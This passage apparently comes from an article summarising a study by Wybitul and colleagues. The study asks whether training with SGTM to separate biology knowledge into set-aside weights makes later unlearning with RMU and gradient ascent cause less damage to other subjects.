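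The researchers trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They used SGTM, which steers biology text into set-aside weights, for anywhere from none to all of the training, and didn't delete those weights afterwards. The more SGTM a model had received, the less entangled biology was with other text in its activations. The researchers then made every model unlearn biology and compared how much worse the models became on other text at the same rise in biology loss. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much on other text as the most entangled one. With a third method, which pushes weights away from their starting values, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, a difference within the margin of error.

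This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning less precise. But SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so some of the benefit may come from that concentration rather than from lower entanglement. RMU's results also didn't track entanglement perfectly, since a model with only 20% SGTM did about as well as the least entangled ones.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science are a better comparison for the virology that Zephyr-7B lost, because they are closely related to the target knowledge and the unlearning methods had no training text to protect them. On these subjects, gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models as in the others. RMU showed no clear pattern, and Wybitul and colleagues think its effects were too small to measure reliably. Developers also have to separate the knowledge during the main training,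 so this approach can't help those who start with a finished model.
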